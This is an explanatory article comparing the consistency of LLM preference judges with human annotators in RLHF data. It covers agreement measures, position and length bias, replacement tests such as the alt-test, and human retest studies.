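# Are AI preference labelers more self-consistent than human annotators?

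## How preference labels are made and what it means for them to be consistent

A preference label records which of two answers to the same request is better. Companies that build chatbots train their language models on thousands of these labels because many requests, unlike arithmetic problems, have no answer that a program could check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing an engaging story, a task where training still depends on someone's judgment.

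The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. In the original form of RLHF, people supply all the labels. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the rest of the method but uses a language model to label, largely because a model is cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that at 2023 prices an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human one about 67 cents.

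A labeler is the person or model that makes the choice. A human labeler is also called an annotator, and a language model instructed to compare or score answers is called an LLM judge. Whether LLM judges are more consistent than human annotators depends on what "consistent" means, which in turn depends on how labels are made.

### A pair in front of a human annotator

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked two chatbots for business etiquette norms in Japan. Both answered with bulleted lists, one with advice on dress and learning a few Japanese phrases and the other with advice on titles and eye contact. The request and its two answers make up a preference pair.

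Wang and colleagues at Nvidia published the full guidelines for their own set of about 40,000 pairs, so we can follow how one of their annotators would handle this one. The annotator first checks whether the pair belongs in the data, and skips it if, for example, it contains private personal details or asks for medical or legal advice. This pair, about Japanese etiquette, passes. The annotator then rates each answer separately, from 1 to 5, on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. The annotator may use a search engine to check facts, such as whether a firm handshake goes with the bow, but may not use AI tools.

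The annotator then marks one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and writes 10 to 50 words to justify the choice. The mark has to fit the helpfulness ratings. "Much better" requires a gap of at least two points, and "slightly better" allows a gap of at most one. Annotators can mark both answers as useless, but they can't mark a tie. If they find the two answers equally good, they have to mark the shorter one as slightly better.

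Under that tie rule, two annotators who both see a tie will both choose the shorter list, so their labels will match even though neither found a difference in quality. Some of the consistency in a data set comes from conventions like this. Other designs let annotators record a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected people's preferences between answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, using a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle and optional notes. Without a tie option or a tie rule, an annotator who sees no difference can only guess.

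Wang and colleagues combined several annotators' marks into each label. They collected three to five marks per pair, kept the three that were closest together and averaged them. Suppose five annotators score the etiquette pair −2, −1, −1, 1 and 3, where negative numbers favor the first answer. The three closest are −2, −1 and −1, the average rounds to −1, and the pair enters the data as "first answer slightly better". The label doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the second answer. Wang and colleagues discarded any pair whose three closest marks spanned more than two points. Agreement figures computed after such filtering cover only the data that was kept, so they are higher than figures computed from the annotators' raw choices would be.

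### The same pair in front of an LLM judge

Zheng and colleagues gave the etiquette pair to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Their prompt included the request and the two answers, under the names Assistant A and Assistant B. They instructed GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail, and not to favor an answer for its position, its length, or its assistant's name. GPT-4 wrote a short comparison and ended with A, B, or C for a tie. The 58 people who labeled answers for the same benchmark, most of them graduate students, received nearly the same instruction, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly.

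A judge that slightly prefers A and one that strongly prefers A both output the same letter, so the letter doesn't record the strength of the preference. Lee and colleagues, working with Google's PaLM 2 models, instead took the label from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next piece of text. They ended their prompt with "Preferred Response=" and looked only at the probabilities of "1" and "2" coming next. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.42 and "2" a probability of 0.18, rescaling them to sum to one gives a label of 0.7 and 0.3. In a variant, the model first writes out its reasons, and the researchers append them to the prompt before reading off the probabilities in the same way.

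They also ran every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives answer X a probability of 0.7 when X comes first, and gives answer Y 0.6 when Y comes first. X then gets 0.7 from one run and 0.4 from the other, for an average of 0.55. The final label is X, and someone who sees only that label can't tell that the judge favored whichever answer came first both times. Averaging over both orders is still in use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, ran its LLM judges both with and without it.

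Consistency also depends on temperature, which controls how much randomness a language model uses when it writes. At 0 the model always writes the most probable next piece of text. At 1 it draws the next piece at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so a written comparison can change between runs and lead to a different verdict. Lee and colleagues give an example in which PaLM 2 had to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post asking whether a cat adoption agency owed a refund for kittens with a parasite. At temperature 0 it chose the first summary. At temperature 1 it favored the second, and its written comparison wrongly credited that summary with naming the disease, which only the first does.

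Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, but the way a provider batches requests and rounds numbers can still change an output (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*). Lowering the temperature, a setting people don't have, can make a model repeat itself more often without improving its ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### From labels to a chatbot

In the usual setup, labels reach the chatbot through a reward model, which is a language model that developers train to give any single answer a score. The difference between two scores translates into a probability that a labeler would prefer X to Y:

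probability that X wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible, which pushes chosen answers up and rejected ones down. The chatbot then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well. A penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot helps keep it from producing strange text that happens to earn high scores. RLHF and RLAIF share all of these steps and differ in who supplies the labels. Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model and having an LLM judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. With either kind of labeler, a reward model learns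 from labels alone, so its training can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a real preference.

### Agreement with others, with oneself and across orders

A claim that a labeler is "consistent" can refer to any of three measurements. Inter-rater agreement is how often two labelers give the same label to the same pair of answers. Self-agreement is how often one labeler gives the same label when shown the same pair again. Order consistency is how often a labeler picks the same answer after the two answers swap places. A labeler that tends to favor the answer in a particular position, regardless of its content, has a position bias, which usually shows up as low order consistency.

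The etiquette pair shows the last of these, though each comparison reads sensibly by itself. With the first chatbot's list on top, GPT-4 rated that list more detailed and cited its advice on dress and language. With the lists swapped, GPT-4 rated the other list more detailed and cited its advice on titles and eye contact.

The measurements can differ widely, as in this invented example. Three labelers judge four pairs, each with an answer X and an answer Y. They go through all the pairs three times, with X first in the first two rounds and Y first in the third. A fourth labeler, included for comparison, chooses X, Y, X, Y.

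| Labeler | X first | X first, again | Y first | Self-agreement | Order consistency | Agreement with fourth labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | X X X X | X X X X | Y Y Y Y | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | X X Y Y | X X Y Y | X X Y Y | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reads closely, but erratic | X Y X X | Y Y X Y | X X X Y | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The last two columns use the first round of labels as the baseline. The labeler that always picks the first answer gives the same labels when pairs are repeated, but chooses the other answer whenever the order is swapped. The labeler that always picks the longer answer passes both the repeat and swap tests, though it judges only length. The erratic reader gives contradictory labels on half the pairs but still matches the fourth labeler best in every round.

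The erratic reader's 50% order consistency is not a sign of position bias, because the reader changes its answer just as often when the order stays the same. Order consistency therefore means little unless we also know how often the labeler repeats its answer when the order is fixed.

Researchers also measure repetition in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. A repeat counted as a match if it favored the same answer, even if the strength of the preference had changed from "slightly" to "much". In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had models score single answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and counted only answers that received three identical scores. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and reported a flip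 rate, the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. A judge that chooses X in 43 runs and Y in 7 has a flip rate of 14%, but two of those runs picked at random match only about 75% of the time, not 86%. The 75% figure is the one to compare with a person who labels a pair twice. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers from run to run, so position bias can affect the flip rate.

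Inter-rater agreement can also mislead because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, a model can appear to agree with humans better than humans agree with each other just by siding with the majority. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so agreement among the humans is one third. A model that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement with humans is two thirds.

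### Agreement beyond chance

Two labelers can agree often without sharing any view of the answers. If both pick the first answer 80% of the time for no good reason, they will both land on it for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both land on the second answer for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68% of pairs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

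If these two labelers agree on 85% of pairs, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each had picked the first answer only half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the base rates. When Yagubyan compared two OpenAI models, for example, 76% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.51. For graded scales, Wang and colleagues use a weighted kappa, in which two labelers marking opposite answers "much better" counts as a far larger disagreement than marking opposite answers "slightly better".

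Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of labelers and allows for missing labels. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The conventional threshold varies. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, treats values above 0.67 as acceptable, while *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

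The formulas for alpha and kappa are the same whether the labels come from different labelers or from repeated runs of one. Alpha measures inter-rater agreement in *MÖVE*, where the raters are three models from three companies, and self-agreement in *Rating Roulette*, where they are three runs of one model. For the labeler that always picks the first answer, kappa across two identical rounds is undefined. Observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the labeler's perfect agreement can't be distinguished from chance.

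### Two kinds of error, two readings of consistency

Random error varies from one judgment to the next. A tired annotator might skim the etiquette lists on Friday and pick the worse one, but would have picked the better one on Monday. Such errors go in both directions, so they cancel out when many judgments are combined. If each judgment is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%.

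Systematic error pushes labels in the same direction each time. If a labeler favors longer answers, it will keep picking a padded list over a concise one, and taking a majority vote over repeated labels won't correct the error. Self-agreement detects only random error, while order consistency also detects position bias, which is one kind of systematic error. As the table showed, neither test detects a preference for length, which can be found only by comparing the labels with an outside standard.

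In its summary of the synthetic data chapter in Lambert's book, the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", in contrast to preference data from models. Noise here means random error, and bias means systematic error. If the contrast holds, high self-agreement in an LLM judge could mean that its labels are accurate or that it repeats the same systematic error.

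A model may repeat its labels because it applies the same criteria to every pair without getting tired or bored. Its labels then contain the judgment a good annotator would make, and a reward model should learn more from each of them. But the repetition may also come from biases that affect every run. In that case the model's mistakes recur, collecting more labels does not average them out, and the reward model learns them too. Zheng and colleagues recognized this possibility in 2023. A change to their prompt made GPT-4's verdicts more stable when the order of the answers was swapped, but they cautioned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy. Tiwari has since found two small open models that gave identical scores on more than 90% of answers while tracking human scores only weakly.

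High self-agreement fits both readings equally well, so measuring more of it cannot show which is right. Telling them apart requires comparing the repeated verdicts with something independent, such as other people's labels or a checkable answer, and seeing whether the errors go in different directions or mostly in one. Both readings are also based on the assumption that models repeat their verdicts, but Yagubyan's judges, at their default temperature, departed from their own majority verdict in about one run in seven.

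## Agreement with other raters: people with people, and models with people

The claim that language models label as well as people rests mainly on inter-rater agreement, and its usual source is a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They built a benchmark called MT-Bench from 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and gave each question a follow-up. For example, after asking for a travel blog post about Hawaii, they asked for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, a small model with no chat training, to GPT-4.

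GPT-4 and 58 human raters judged pairs of answers. Each person judged at least 20 questions, which produced about 3,000 human votes. On first answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both percentages exclude ties, and including them shrinks or eliminates GPT-4's lead.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, no ties | 85% of 859 | 81% of 479 |
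| First answers, ties included | 66% of 1,343 | 63% of 721 |
| Follow-up answers, no ties | 85% of 864 | 82% of 474 |
| Follow-up answers, ties included | 66% of 1,325 | 67% of 707 |

### The effect of leaving out ties

GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when it picked the same answer both times. If its verdict flipped, they recorded a tie. Their headline figures exclude every comparison in which either rater had a tie, which removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons (36%) between GPT-4 and a person on first answers. In some of these, GPT-4 or the person had found the answers equal, and in others GPT-4 had followed the order of the answers. The 85% agreement therefore covers only pairs on which GPT-4's verdict was stable. The human raters voted once per pair, so their ties were dropped, but no similar check removed their less stable votes.

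Excluding ties can make a much weaker judge look nearly as good as a stronger one. Zheng and colleagues also sampled about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors on 64% of votes, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 53%. Without ties, the rates were 87% and 84%, but fewer than half of Claude-v1's comparisons remained.

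Part of the drop from 85% to 66% comes from chance, because two raters guessing at random agree half the time when there are two possible verdicts but only a third of the time when there are three. If we correct for this as kappa does, GPT-4's agreement with people still falls, from 0.70 to 0.49, and people's agreement with each other falls from 0.62 to about 0.45.

GPT-4's lead is also small compared with sampling error. The difference between 85% and 81% would have a standard error of about two percentage points even if every comparison were independent, and they aren't, because the same raters supplied many of them. The data support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but not that it agreed more often.

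Agreement also depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of non-tied votes when the two chatbots were evenly matched, and on nearly all when one was far better. MT-Bench included lopsided pairings such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, which raise the average for any competent rater. A labeler choosing between two answers of similar quality will probably agree with people less than 85% of the time.

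To allow for the advantage of siding with the majority, Zheng and colleagues also compared each type of rater with the majority of human votes. On non-tied first answers, people matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%. This comparison favors people because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, and each pair has so few votes that one vote has a real effect.

When GPT-4 and a person disagreed, the voting page showed the person GPT-4's written judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-4 can help people judge better. Some of the raters who were willing to change their vote had probably made a mistake. But they saw an argument against their choice and none in its favor, so some may have deferred to a fluent explanation.

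### Summaries and chat answers

Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on a narrower task, choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post. The largest PaLM 2 model made the same choice as a human annotator in 78.0% of cases. The OpenAI researchers who built the data set had estimated that people agree with each other in 73% to 77% of cases, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the model performed well in absolute terms.

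The two figures cover different items. Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which the annotator was highly confident, with a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a scale where the middle marks doubt. The 73–77% estimate is for the data set in general. People presumably agree more on pairs they feel sure about, so two people might well have exceeded 78% on the filtered pairs. The 78.0% is also the best result from eleven prompts, the worst of which reached 69.8%. Model size mattered more than prompt wording, as the two smaller PaLM 2 models agreed with people on 73.8% and 62.7% of the pairs.

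Agreement was lower for chat answers, which had no confidence filter. With the best prompts, AI labels matched human labels on 69.1% of pairs when judging which answer was more helpful, and on 72.1% when judging which was less harmful. These pairs came from a public Anthropic data set. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from the same data set, with two students per pair. The two students gave the same label on 59% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.40.

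When both students picked a side, they agreed about 72% of the time, close to PaLM 2's 69–72%. Their overall agreement was lower, at 59%, because they could also answer "none". Exactly one of the two did so on 22% of the pairs, and they chose opposite sides on 19%. Students answered "none" about 20% of the time overall, so both must have done so on roughly 9% of pairs, which leaves about 50% on which they picked the same side. However, the students judged a different sample from PaLM 2 and had deliberately vague instructions.

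Filtering also changes these results. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64 when Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 13% of pairs on which the two students differed most, even though no labels changed.

### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

It may seem odd that a model could match people better than people match each other. It can happen if the model makes fewer random errors. Suppose that in every pair there is one answer that people on the whole consider better, and that each person picks it with probability p. Two people agree when both pick that answer or both miss it:

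agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 81%, p has to be about 0.89. A model that picks the same answer with probability q agrees with a person at this rate:

agreement between the model and a person = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For this to equal 85% when p is 0.89, q must be about 0.94. On these assumptions, GPT-4 missed the shared choice on 6% of pairs, and a typical rater missed it on 11%. Comparing a person with the model instead of with another person replaces one set of human errors with the model's smaller set. Even a perfect labeler would agree with these raters only 89% of the time, because the raters themselves miss the shared choice on the other 11% of pairs.

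The calculation assumes that there are only two options, all raters judge the same items, the items are equally hard, and errors are independent. The sampling error in the 81% and 85% is also large enough that p and q could be equal.

The formula doesn't hold when raters can choose a tie, because two raters can then both miss the shared choice and still disagree with each other. The comparison is also invalid if the raters judge different items. Applying the formulas to the summary figures would give a p of 0.84 to 0.87 for people and a q of 0.88 to 0.91 for PaLM 2, but the confidence filter may account for some or all of PaLM 2's lead.

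Dependent errors can do more damage, as an invented example shows. Suppose that on four pairs in five, both people and the model pick the better answer 95% of the time. In the remaining fifth, the worse answer contains a lot of padding, and people choose it 70% of the time while the model always does. Two people then agree on 84% of all pairs, and the model agrees with a person on 86%. The formulas would give accuracies of 0.91 for people and 0.94 for the model, almost the same as the result for MT-Bench. But people actually pick the better answer 82% of the time, and the model only 76%. The model agrees with a person more often than two people agree with each other because it always makes the mistake that people make 70% of the time.

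Differences in item difficulty cause another problem. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin flips, two people agree 75% of the time. A perfect labeler also agrees with them 75% of the time, since nothing predicts a coin flip, but the formula would put its maximum at 85%. So comparing a model's agreement rate with the human rate isn't enough to tell whether the model is accurate or noisy.

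### Tests for replacing an annotator

Raw agreement rates don't establish how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure, the alt-test, that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator better matches the remaining ones. The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.

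The model beats an annotator if the share of items on which it does at least as well is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The allowance reflects the lower cost of a model's labels, and is usually 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the model and the annotator each do at least as well as the other on 90 of 100 items. They are tied, but an allowance of 0.1 can be enough to give the model the win. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the annotators. Passing therefore means that the model is a reasonable choice given its lower cost, not necessarily that it labels better than people.

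Calderon and colleagues tested six pre-2025 models on ten data sets. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones and passed the test on eight of the ten. On one data set, a part of MT-Bench, three expert raters agreed 66% of the time with a kappa of 0.49, similar to the MT-Bench figures that include ties.

The alt-test requires the same annotators to label many of the same items. In large preference data sets, many people often label a few pairs each, and some data sets don't record who labeled what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November 2026 that needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone. It works as follows:

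1. Draw items at random from the data set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels to form an all-human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the model's label.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels, and subtract the first from the second.
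5. Add a margin equal to a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1.
6. Repeat these steps 300 times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin grows as people agree less. The permitted drop in alpha from swapping in the model is 0.01 when the human alpha is 0.90, and about 0.07 when it is 0.28. Omar and colleagues set the margin using simulations with known right answers. With 200 items, models less noisy than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and noisier models passed about 1% of the time.

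They found similar results on a set of photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But a photograph of, say, a cat or a truck has a right answer, so this result only indirectly supports using the test on preferences.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, using each model only on the kinds of data it can process. When the models reasoned before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35.3%) passed. When each model used the prompt that worked best for it, 95 (47.3%) passed, though trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model on the panel than without it, as the calculation for a less noisy labeler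 predicts.

Results depended heavily on the task. Every text model passed at guessing star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 data sets with at least one prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller open model.

The data set closest to chatbot training is MultiPref, in which people marked on a five-point scale which of two answers they preferred and how strongly. Each pair has four human labels. Alpha was 0.28 for panels of three people, and the table gives alpha after each model replaced one of them.

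| Model on the panel | Alpha, reasoning prompt | Highest alpha with any prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (three people) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.14 | 0.24 |
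| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These figures understate how much the models differ from people, because only two of the three pairs of labels on a mixed panel involve the model. If a model uses the five labels about as often as people do, its agreement with a typical person differs from the agreement between two people by 1.5 times the change in the table. That gives roughly 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.22 for the two GPT-5.6 models, compared with 0.28 between two people. So some 2026 models match people on this task, but others do not, including some from a leading company. With the reasoning prompt, four of the small open models lowered alpha by more than the margin.

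The two tests also don't always agree: on the nine data sets that suit both, their results matched in 68 of 94 cases. On a set of texts that people had labeled for irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. Irony has no answer key, so nobody can say which result was right.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labeled at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Their four data sets of preferences between generated images, web pages, videos and voices fall short of that, with human alphas from 0.01 to 0.12, but MultiPref meets it.

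No test of this kind can detect errors that models share with people, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. Using human labels as the standard also makes it slightly harder for a model to pass when it avoids a human mistake. In simulations where people were biased, a more accurate model passed 100% of the time when it shared their bias and 91% of the time when it didn't.

### When human disagreement is information

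For some pairs, disagreement between people may reflect a real difference in taste, although it has counted as error so far. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a playful answer to a formal one, and that each of them would give the same answer every time. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always picks the playful answer agrees with people 60% of the time, so it looks like a less noisy labeler than a person, even though each person is perfectly consistent. Its labels also omit the preference of the other 40%.

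Omar and colleagues argue that this usually doesn't matter for training, because training needs one target per item and the useful part of human labels is what people share. They make an exception for studies of how people differ. Their distinction is less clear for reward models. The usual formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability, and a 60–40 split corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points. If every label says the playful answer is better, training makes the lead as large as possible. The split therefore determines how much better the model should rate one answer, even though each answer gets a single score.

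For cases where the variation matters, Omar and colleagues designed an equivalence version of their test. A model passes only if the mixed panels' alpha stays within the margin in both directions, so it fails if it makes the labels either much more or much less uniform. A model that fails may still be better than people, but it isn't interchangeable with them.

In simulations with the original margin, models less noisy than people passed the standard test 98% of the time and the equivalence test 3% of the time. The equivalence test also needs more data. With a slightly wider margin, models exactly as noisy as people passed it only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. Omar and colleagues have tried the equivalence test only in simulation. On MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha by 0.05, which is within the original margin of about 0.07, so that increase alone would not make it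 fail the equivalence test.

A model could match the overall amount of disagreement among people without representing anyone's view, simply by differing from the majority at random. When the data include information about the annotators, researchers can run the standard test separately for each group. Omar and colleagues did this with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three all failed for the 22 Latinx raters.

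Those failures were narrow, and running 13 tests per model makes at least one failure by chance more likely. Their simulations with two groups that held different views show the general risk more clearly. When one group was much larger, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it represented that group's views with less noise than the people did. Dsouza and Kovatchev raise a related worry that models' tendency to agree with each other more than people do may reflect bias and a lack of diversity.

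It is hard to tell from a single round of labels how much human disagreement reflects lasting differences of opinion. Dsouza and Kovatchev had their students judge the same material in two formats, by choosing between two answers and by rating each answer separately from 1 to 5. The cases on which two students disagreed strongly in one format had only about a 25% overlap with those in the other. They concluded that very few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of annotators.

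If so, much of the disagreement is weak evidence about the answers. But two labels per pair don't show much, because when opinion is evenly divided, two randomly chosen people will still agree half the time, and a contested pair can easily look uncontested. Distinguishing real differences of opinion from careless rating requires many labels for each pair, or a second round of labels from the same people.

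## How often people contradict their own earlier labels

Calling an LLM judge inconsistent implies a comparison with people, but data on how consistent people are is usually missing. *Rating Roulette* notes that existing benchmarks for generated text have no data on how often their human raters agree with themselves. Large preference data sets have the same gap because the same person rarely rates the same output twice, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Retesting also takes time and money, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes.

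### How a retest works

A self-agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long researchers waited before showing annotators the same item again. If the delay is short, annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose they would repeat 70% of their labels if they judged every item afresh, but they remember a third of their choices and stick to them. Measured self-agreement is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 70%, or 80%. A long delay reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, and real changes of mind then count as inconsistency.

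Researchers usually hide the repeats among other items and may also disguise them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with six of the choices repeated over as many as ten sessions. The researchers randomly switched the patients between left and right and shuffled the list of facts about them to make the repeats harder to notice. However, when the patients switch sides, position bias also lowers self-agreement.

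A language model that starts each run afresh has no access to its earlier label. The fairest comparison would be with a person who has forgotten their first label but hasn't changed their mind, and no choice of delay between the two labeling rounds guarantees both.

### Retests on chatbot answers

The most direct evidence is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which covered only 75 pairs of chatbot answers. Both answers in a pair came from the same recent model, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5, but only one drew on personal information about the participant. Participants favored the same answer both times on 51 pairs (68%). That included 34 of the 46 pairs where they first called one answer "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 where they first called it "slightly better" (59%). In some of the other pairs, participants may have switched to "about the same", which also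 counted as a failure to repeat.

If we ignore ties and assume all pairs are equally hard, 68% self-agreement means each judgment matches the person's usual choice 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A perfect predictor of those usual choices would therefore match only 80% of the labels. AlpacaFarm, a simulator of RLHF, flips 25% of its simulated labels at random, but that rate is a modeling choice rather than a measurement.

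With only 75 pairs from ten people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is wider once you account for several pairs coming from the same person. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, retested eight annotators on a related task, rating how similar two chatbot answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each annotator saw three pairs again, at least twelve items later and with the answers swapped. Of the 24 repeated pairs, 16 got the same rating for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point.

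These rates of 67% to 79% are hard to compare with the 68% for preferences because the tests differ. Repeating an exact rating on a five-point scale is harder than favoring the same side again, but remembering an answer from a dozen items ago is easier than remembering one from three days ago. Judging whether two answers are alike is also a different task from judging which is better.

Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme examples in PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers collected 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how often people are consistent.

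### A person's own noise and differences between people

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical model of labeling that separates the label each annotator believes is right from errors in expressing that belief. If people's views stay the same between sessions, only these errors can make them disagree with themselves. We can therefore separate beliefs from errors by comparing self-agreement with inter-rater agreement.

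Suppose that one annotator picks answer X with probability a and another picks it with probability b, and that these probabilities stay the same over time. Their rates of disagreement with themselves are 2a(1 − a) and 2b(1 − b), and their rate of disagreement with each other is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). A little algebra gives:

disagreement with each other = average disagreement with themselves + (a − b)²

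If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the annotators contradict themselves 18% and 48% of the time, for an average of 33%. They disagree with each other 42% of the time. The extra 9 percentage points come from the difference in their views.

Some of the best data for this comparison come from WMT, an annual workshop that evaluates machine translation systems. In 2008 its organizers asked competitors, volunteers and some paid annotators to rank several translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. They repeated 10% of the items for each judge and drew 40% from a pool that all judges shared. They broke each ranking into pairs, which makes the task similar to labeling which of two chatbot answers is better. Judges also ranked translations of short phrases and, in a third task, marked phrases as acceptable or not.

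| Task | Same judge, twice | Two judges | Kappa, same judge | Kappa, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking whole sentences | 69% | 58% | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Ranking short phrases | 83% | 67% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Accepting or rejecting phrases | 93% | 82% | 0.86 | 0.64 |

When ranking whole sentences, judges contradicted themselves on 31% of comparisons and each other on 42%. Roughly three quarters of the disagreement between judges therefore came from noise within each judge, and a quarter from differences between them. Allowing ties changes the last term of the formula but not how the split works. Noise accounted for about half of the disagreement on short phrases and about 40% on yes-or-no judgments. These noise shares are approximate because the items judges repeated were not all the same as the items they shared with other judges, and they are too low if judges remembered some earlier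 answers.

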